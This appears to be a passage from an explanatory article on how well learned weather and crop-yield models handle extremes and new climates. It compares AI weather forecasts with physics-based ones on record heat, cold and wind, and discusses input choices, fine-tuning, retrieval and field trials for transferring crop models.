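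Over the whole year's weather, the learned models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi mostly beat HRES, the high-resolution physics-based forecast from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. The exception was Pangu-Weather on temperature. For record-breaking weather, HRES had the smaller error at almost every lead time, and the gap was widest for forecasts a few days ahead. The learned models also predicted too few records. The larger the margin by which a record was broken, the more they underestimated it, almost in proportion.

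Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in 2018 and across different climate zones. They say the learned models behave as if they had a soft cap near the most extreme local value in the training data, and conclude that the models have a structural problem with extrapolation.

### An average and a probability

The learned models in that study each gave a single number. GraphCast's developers trained it to minimise squared error, which favours the average of the possible outcomes. The developers of Pangu-Weather and Fuxi used absolute error, which favours the median, the middle outcome. The average and the median are the same when the possible outcomes follow a bell curve.

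Suppose the local record is 40 °C, and the best available information says that tomorrow's temperature follows a bell curve with a mean of 38 °C and a standard deviation of 2 °C. The ideal single forecast is 38 °C, which has no bias over many such days. But on the days that break the record, it is always more than 2 °C too low.

| Days counted | Average actual temperature | Average error of the ideal forecast |
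|---|---|---|
| All days | 38.0 °C | 0 |
| Days above 40 °C | 41.1 °C | −3.1 °C |
| Days above 42 °C | 42.7 °C | −4.7 °C |

Underprediction that grows with the margin by which a day breaks the record can come from the way researchers select the days. When they select record days, the forecast looks too low, especially on the most extreme ones, even if no better forecast was possible with the information available. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Beyond the record* against the claim of a soft cap.

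A probabilistic forecast for the same day would give a 16% chance of a record. It can be scored with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the record is broken and 0 if it isn't. Lower scores are better. Over many such days, a forecast of 16% averages 0.13, one of 0% averages 0.16 and one of 50% averages 0.25. Days without a record are scored too, so a forecaster can't gain by always predicting one.

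The averaging argument explains only part of the original result. If HRES were one random draw from the same bell curve, its forecasts on record days would also average 38 °C, and the extra scatter would raise the RMSE on those days from 3.2 to 3.8 °C. HRES must have had better information about those days or benefited from the way the study scored it.

For temperature, how learned models compare with HRES depends heavily on the reference data used for scoring. Following common practice, Zhang and colleagues measured the learned models' errors against ERA5 and HRES's errors against the analysis from which its forecasts start. That analysis was slightly less extreme on the records they had picked from ERA5. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the comparison on a coarser map, using the same reference for every model. In two-day forecasts of ERA5's heat and cold records, all three learned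 models had smaller errors than HRES when the reference was ERA5, but HRES had the smallest errors when it was the HRES analysis. Zhang and colleagues had also found HRES ahead when they scored it and the operational versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather against the HRES analysis.

Wind was different. Whichever dataset Van Velthoven and colleagues used, HRES had smaller errors on the wind records that occurred.

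### Do probabilistic models do better on records?

An ensemble is a set of forecasts meant to span the possible outcomes. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, tested two learned ensembles, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, against the European Centre's physics-based ensemble on heat in 2022. They also tested the physics-based ensemble after a statistical correction of the kind many weather services apply.

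| Ensemble | Heat records above every member | Improvement in Brier score for records, three days ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Physics-based | 39–45% | |
| Physics-based, corrected | 9–16% | 14% |
| WeatherGen | 11–21% | 21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 9–17% | 24% |

The improvements are relative to the uncorrected physics-based ensemble. That ensemble missed many records because its forecasts were too close together, especially on the warm side. A statistical correction fixed most of those misses but predicted records too often. So the share of missed records is weak evidence about whether physics or learning handles new extremes better. The Brier scores are stronger evidence because they also penalise false alarms.

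Measurements from 5,778 weather stations gave the same ranking with smaller gaps. Between 50 and 52% of heat records lay above every member of the learned ensembles, compared with 62 to 63% for the physics-based ensemble. The ranking was less clear against ERA5, where the physics-based ensemble had the better Brier score for records at some lead times. Different cases often count as records in ERA5 and the HRES analysis. In 2022, ERA5 had about 623,000 record cases and the HRES analysis had about 796,000, but only 317,000 were in both.

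Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four learned ensembles on heat, cold and wind, starting with a threshold at the old record and moving it progressively further beyond. Their score covered both the chance and the size of an exceedance. For forecasts two days ahead, with the threshold at the record, the learned ensembles scored 18 to 34% better than the physics-based one on heat and 34 to 41% better on cold. Ten days ahead, the advantage for heat was only 2 to 10%. One of the four was worse than the physics-based ensemble on wind throughout, and two others lost their advantage for the most extreme wind records at longer lead times.

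For heat, WeatherNext 2's measured advantage over the physics-based ensemble grew as the threshold rose, reaching between 55 and 62% at the highest one. But only 28 cases in the whole year passed that threshold, and some were probably part of the same heatwave. The physics-based ensemble also gave such extremes about eight times the probability their frequency justified, so much of the gain came from fewer false alarms. On those 28 cases, WeatherNext 2 scored 18% worse than the physics-based ensemble.

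The replies give good reasons to think that learned ensembles can produce useful probabilities for record heat, and that the 2020 results don't prove a general inability to extrapolate. But they don't prove that learned models can extrapolate. Van Velthoven and colleagues note that a local record may resemble weather from elsewhere in a global model's training data. For example, a temperature that is new to London may be ordinary in Seville. Wessel and colleagues say explicitly that their results don't rule out limits on extrapolation.

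Wessel and colleagues counted a temperature as a record if it exceeded everything from 1979 to 2017, but Van Velthoven and colleagues used 2022 forecasts from a version of WeatherNext 2 trained on data through 2021. If Wessel and colleagues used the same version, some of their "records" were not new to the model even locally. A more direct test, which they mention, is to retrain the model without extreme events and see whether it can still forecast them.

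A crop model trained in a cool region is harder to carry over to a new climate than these weather models, because its training data has no equivalent of Seville. The physics of air is also the same in both cities, whereas seed, soil and farming may all differ between two crop regions.

### Counting warmth instead of days

Two climates can look different mainly because of how the table describes them. In the maize example, the crop is halfway to ripeness on day 70 at 18 °C, day 50 at 22 °C and day 35 at 28 °C. Suppose a model trained in the coolest region learns that rain between days 60 and 80 helps maize, which is near flowering then. At 28 °C the crop ripens on day 70, so the same column records rain mostly around harvest.

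The remedy is to measure time in accumulated warmth. The crop goes from 43 to 57% of its heat requirement on days 60 to 80 in the cool region, days 43 to 57 at 22 °C, and days 30 to 40 at 28 °C. Rain during this stage affects the crop in much the same way in all three places, so a relation learned in one is more likely to hold in the others. Matching satellite images to the local growing season, which made a large difference to the Prithvi crop maps, serves the same purpose.

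For their inputs, Folberth and colleagues summarized the weather over the whole season, the first quarter of the crop's heat requirement, the second half (when the crop is most sensitive to drought) and the 30 days before planting. They then trained boosted trees to imitate a global crop model called EPIC, using its simulations for one climate model's past and future climate. Tested on the projections of four other climate models, the trees had an R² of 0.97 to 0.98 and an RMSE of 0.49 to 0.65 tonnes per hectare. Errors were largest in dry regions.

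The score shows that such inputs can carry most of the information EPIC uses. It is weaker evidence that the trees can extrapolate, because the training data covered croplands worldwide and already included warmer futures. The trees also learned from EPIC's yields, so they would repeat its mistakes about real crops.

In atmospheric science, Beucler and colleagues (2024) call this approach climate-invariant machine learning. One of their changes was to replace specific humidity, the mass of water vapour in a kilogram of air, with relative humidity. Air at 20 °C can hold about 15 grams per kilogram and air at 30 °C about 27. If relative humidity ranges from 40 to 90% in both climates, specific humidity ranges from about 6 to 13 grams per kilogram in the cooler one and 11 to 24 in the warmer one, so the specific humidity ranges overlap very little. With several such changes, their neural networks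 stayed accurate across a wide range of simulated climates in three atmospheric models.

A restated input needs to have similar values in both climates and the same relation to yield. Relative humidity can fail the second condition because plants lose water according to how far the air is from saturation, which also depends on temperature. At 60% relative humidity, the air is about 0.9 kilopascals short of saturation at 20 °C and 1.7 at 30 °C, so the warmer air dries a crop almost twice as strongly. A yield model given only relative humidity would make the same prediction for both. Choosing a suitable input takes knowledge of how the crop responds to its climate.

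Sweet and colleagues searched for such inputs automatically, looking for weather summaries that keep predicting crop failures. They tested the method on US maize yields simulated by two crop models, training on roughly the first 30 years of a climate record and testing on more than 70 later years. With ten selected inputs, the correlation between the predicted and actual share of places with failed harvests each year was between 0.75 and 0.91. This doesn't show how well the method predicts failures in individual places. The selected inputs used only weather variables that the crop models also use, which could be checked only because the yields were simulated.

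### How many local measurements does it take?

Fine-tuning takes a model trained in the source region and continues its training on records from the target region. Kolluru and colleagues cite several cases in which this restored accuracy, including crop maps in India and canola yields on the Canadian Prairies. They also cite a review which found that methods for adapting crop maps to new regions had recovered 6 to 20 percentage points of accuracy or F1. However, the review found that such corrections typically needed about 3,000 labelled samples per class, or about 39,000 for a map with 13 classes.

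Yield models may need fewer records to fix their largest error, which is often the average yield. Adjei's baseline for Nigeria was too high by about 1,780 kg per hectare, in a country where yields had a standard deviation of 1,222. Suppose that someone measured *n* randomly chosen Nigerian yields and predicted their average everywhere. The expected RMSE would be about

1,222 × √(1 + 1/n)

which is 1,728 kg for a single measurement, 1,411 for three and 1,282 for ten. The baseline had an RMSE of 2,157. Ten measurements would therefore remove nearly all of the error that comes from the wrong average, though the corrected model still couldn't tell a good field from a bad one.

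Correcting the effect of weather takes more data. If yields scatter by 1 tonne around the true relation and temperatures among the local farms have a standard deviation of 1 °C, the effect of a degree estimated from n farms is typically off by 1/√n tonnes. With ten farms, this error is about 0.3 tonnes, as large as the effect of a degree in the cool-region formula from the first section. With 100 farms, it is 0.1 tonnes. Choosing farms with a wider range of temperatures helps more than adding similar ones, since doubling the spread halves the error, which would otherwise take four times as many farms.

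These calculations assume that farms are independent of one another, but harvests from one season share the same weather. A model corrected with data from a wet year may therefore be wrong again in a dry one.

### Borrowing from similar places

When a region has few records, a model can use records from places that behave similarly. In *Retrieval-Augmented Multi-scale Framework for County-Level Crop Yield Prediction Across Large Regions*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this on maize in 630 counties of the US Midwest. They first trained one model on all the counties and recorded its error in each county and year. They treated two counties as similar if the model's errors in them rose and fell together.

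Suppose the model's errors in county A over four years are 2, −6, 1 and 3, and those in county B are 5, −3, 4 and 6. Subtracting each county's average makes the two lists identical. Perhaps both counties have shallow soil that dries out quickly, which the table doesn't record. The method can pick up such conditions because it compares the model's errors.

For each target county, Sun and colleagues took the last five years of records from counties whose similarity exceeded 0.9 on a scale from −1 to 1. They adjusted those yields for differences between years and fine-tuned the model on them. This retrieval step lowered the RMSE by 4 to 12% in each of the five test years. The RMSE without it was only about 30 to 37 grams of carbon per square metre, so the improvement was roughly 25 to 80 kg of dry grain per hectare.

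In contrast, a method that retrieved records with similar environmental inputs did worse than an ordinary LSTM without retrieval in every test year. The two methods also differ in other ways, but the result fits the examples in earlier sections, where places with matching inputs could still have different yields.

Letting the model draw on each county's previous years, including their yields, also reduced the RMSE by 2.0 to 6.1 grams, compared with 1.1 to 3.6 grams for retrieval from other counties.

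These results all come from testing on the next year in counties already in the data. A new region has no past errors to compare, and a short history isn't much better. With only two harvests, subtracting the average makes any two counties look either identical or exactly opposite. With three, random error patterns would still pass the 0.9 threshold about 14% of the time, so around 90 of the 630 counties would match by chance.

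### Putting trials where the data are missing

The most useful new record is often one from conditions that the source lacks. In the toy crop example, the 100 farms are between 14 and 22 °C, and their yields scatter by half a tonne. A quadratic fitted to them has a typical error of 2.7 tonnes at 34 °C.

| Added data | Typical error at 34 °C (t/ha) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.7 |
| 100 more farms between 14 and 22 °C | 1.9 |
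| One trial plot at 28 °C | 1.2 |
| One trial plot at 34 °C | 0.5 |

Matching the single plot at 28 °C would take about 400 extra farms in the source region, and matching the one at 34 °C would take about 2,800. The plot at 28 °C helps because it lies past the peak and shows how sharply the curve bends. That benefit depends on the quadratic being right. If yield fell more steeply than the quadratic beyond 30 °C, only the plot at 34 °C would show it.

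Weather modellers have seen a similar benefit. Zhang and colleagues cite work in which the learned model FourCastNet forecast tropical cyclones much better when its training data included such storms. They suggest adding simulated extremes to the training data, which is easy to do for the atmosphere because its physics is well known. For crops, simulated harvests can be no more accurate than the crop model that produced them.

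A field trial has to separate the causes that are mixed together in the source data, as provenance trials do for seed. The farmer at 34 °C could plant a few plots of the intended variety, irrigate half of them, and repeat the planting over several seasons. This would show how much of any loss comes from heat and how much from lack of water.
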